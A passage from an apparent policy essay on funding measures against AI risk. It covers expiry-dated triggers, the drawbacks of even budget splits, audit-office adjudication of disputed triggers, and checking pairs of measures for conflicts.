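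Expiry dates make it easier to agree on a trigger because they limit the harm from a false alarm. People on both sides also have a reason to accept the trigger based on research pace. Narayanan and Kapoor say their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### How the plan can fail

Splitting a budget evenly can leave some measures with too little money to work, though it is tempting because it offends nobody. Suppose a foundation divides €12 million equally among 12 measures. If an inspection team needs €3 million before it can inspect anyone, its €1 million achieves almost nothing, and the foundation may conclude that inspection doesn't work. It would do better to drop several measures and give the rest enough to work. An even split also gives robust measures no more money than ones that help on a single route.

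A trigger can also be met without anyone acting on it. Sometimes the money is already committed elsewhere, so the reserve should sit in a separate account. More often, people dispute whether the figures count. Both camps have explanations ready for contrary evidence, and officials have an incentive to accept or dispute the figures depending on whether their department would gain or lose money. The national audit office should therefore decide whether the condition has been met, and the money should move automatically unless the owner publishes a reason within 14 days. Developers' own thresholds show the risk of letting one organisation write the definition, judge the evidence and choose the response.

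Measures that are sensible alone can cancel each other out. One ministry might pay for open models to increase competition while another pays to keep the same capability scarce. A new disclosure law could also reduce what a government learns. People with government experience told the 2025 workshop that developers were quite willing to share information informally, and Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could give company lawyers more control over what gets shared. A law that requires a short list of facts and leaves officials free to ask for more would reduce that risk.

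Before approving a budget, a small team should check every pair of measures for such conflicts. Ten measures make 45 pairs, which the team could review in a day or two. It should also look for pairs that strengthen each other. The Institute for Progress notes that greater resilience could raise the level of danger at which a government would have to slow automated research. For example, if hospitals can fix their software within days, a sudden gain in hacking ability does less harm, and inspectors have more time to find out where it came from.
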